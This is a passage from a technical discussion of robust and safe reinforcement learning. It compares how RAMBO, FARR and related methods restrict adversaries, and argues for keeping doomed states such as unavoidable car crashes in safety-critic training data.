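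In a set of mazes, RAMBO scored 67 in total, compared with 46 for the same method without the adversary and 378 for the best method without a world model. Rigter and colleagues mention a possible reason from earlier work, that agents trained in world models are too aggressive and hit the walls. If so, the pessimistic model did not make the agent careful enough about collisions.

RAMBO lowers expected reward and does not train a safety critic. An equivalent for critics would shift the model's predictions towards failure. In the car experiment of Seo and colleagues, the ordinary model predicted a harmless jump out of the unrecorded rectangle. A RAMBO-style model could predict a crash there instead, without needing an ensemble to detect the missing data. But it could just as easily predict crashes in safe places that were not recorded, causing the same kind of false alarm as their uncertainty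 penalty. It also would not help with Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, because the recordings cover those states and actions, so the likelihood term would keep the model predicting the old, wrong speed.

### Impossible, implausible and merely rare

FARR excludes the shove that no robot could withstand, because no policy can get enough reward under it. Yang and colleagues' second policy controls only the robot, so it cannot produce the shove. RAMBO's likelihood term discourages the shove in states that the recordings cover, but elsewhere the model can make every action fail.

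The pattern changes when the simulator has a fault, such as a patch of floor that throws the robot over. FARR allows the fault if some policy can walk around it, because FARR requires only that a condition be solvable, even if it is unrealistic. The second policy could deliberately walk the robot onto the patch. In RAMBO, real recordings of robots crossing that patch would count against the false fall, so only the limit based on closeness to data can detect the error.

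Engineers could combine the limits, for instance by restricting an adversary to solvable conditions and adding a likelihood term that penalises physics contradicting real recordings. None of the four papers tests such a combination.

### Crashes that only an earlier decision could prevent

A feasibility limit can also remove real hazards. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs 25² / (2 × 7), or about 45 m, to stop. If it is any closer at that speed and cannot steer round the lorry, it cannot avoid a collision. A rule that removes unsolvable states from the training data would delete all these states, even though the car must learn not to enter them.

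The recursive target depends on the doomed states. Suppose the car passes the point of no return ten steps before the impact. With a discount of 0.97, the score at that point is 0.74 whatever the car does next. One step earlier, braking still works and has a score of 0, while driving on has a score of 0.97 × 0.74, or 0.72. A safety filter needs this comparison. If the doomed states are missing from the training data, the score for driving on depends on whatever the network happens to output for them. If that output is 0.02, the filter detects no danger and lets the car continue.

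The solution is to test whether a scenario was solvable at its start and then keep the whole run, including the part after the point of no return. FARR fits this approach because it evaluates a condition by the return over a full episode. Early in training, the agent's own mistakes produce the states where failure is unavoidable. Once the agent stops making those mistakes, a second policy like that of Yang and colleagues can continue to produce such states.

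Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend on when the scenario starts. Rempe and colleagues look for an escape only within the six seconds of driving that their traffic model generates. A driver who had kept a greater distance ten seconds earlier might have avoided the collision. Discarding the scene loses a lesson about following distance, because the scenario began too late to include that decision. Engineers could instead start the scenario earlier and search again.

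Some conditions are unsolvable however early the scenario starts. Training a policy on them is mostly wasted effort, but if a critic estimates probabilities, its training data still needs to reflect how often they occur. Leaving them out would make the critic's scores too low, while an unrestricted adversary makes them too high. Lanier and colleagues assume that the real environment is feasible, in which case leaving out unsolvable conditions excludes nothing that would really occur. If a drone will sometimes meet a hurricane, that assumption is false, and the training data should include hurricanes at their natural rate.

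Some actions are better than others even in a hopeless state. Braking before an unavoidable crash reduces the speed of impact, but a binary failure label does not record this. The discounted score gives braking a little credit if it delays the crash, and a critic trained on damage severity could give it more.
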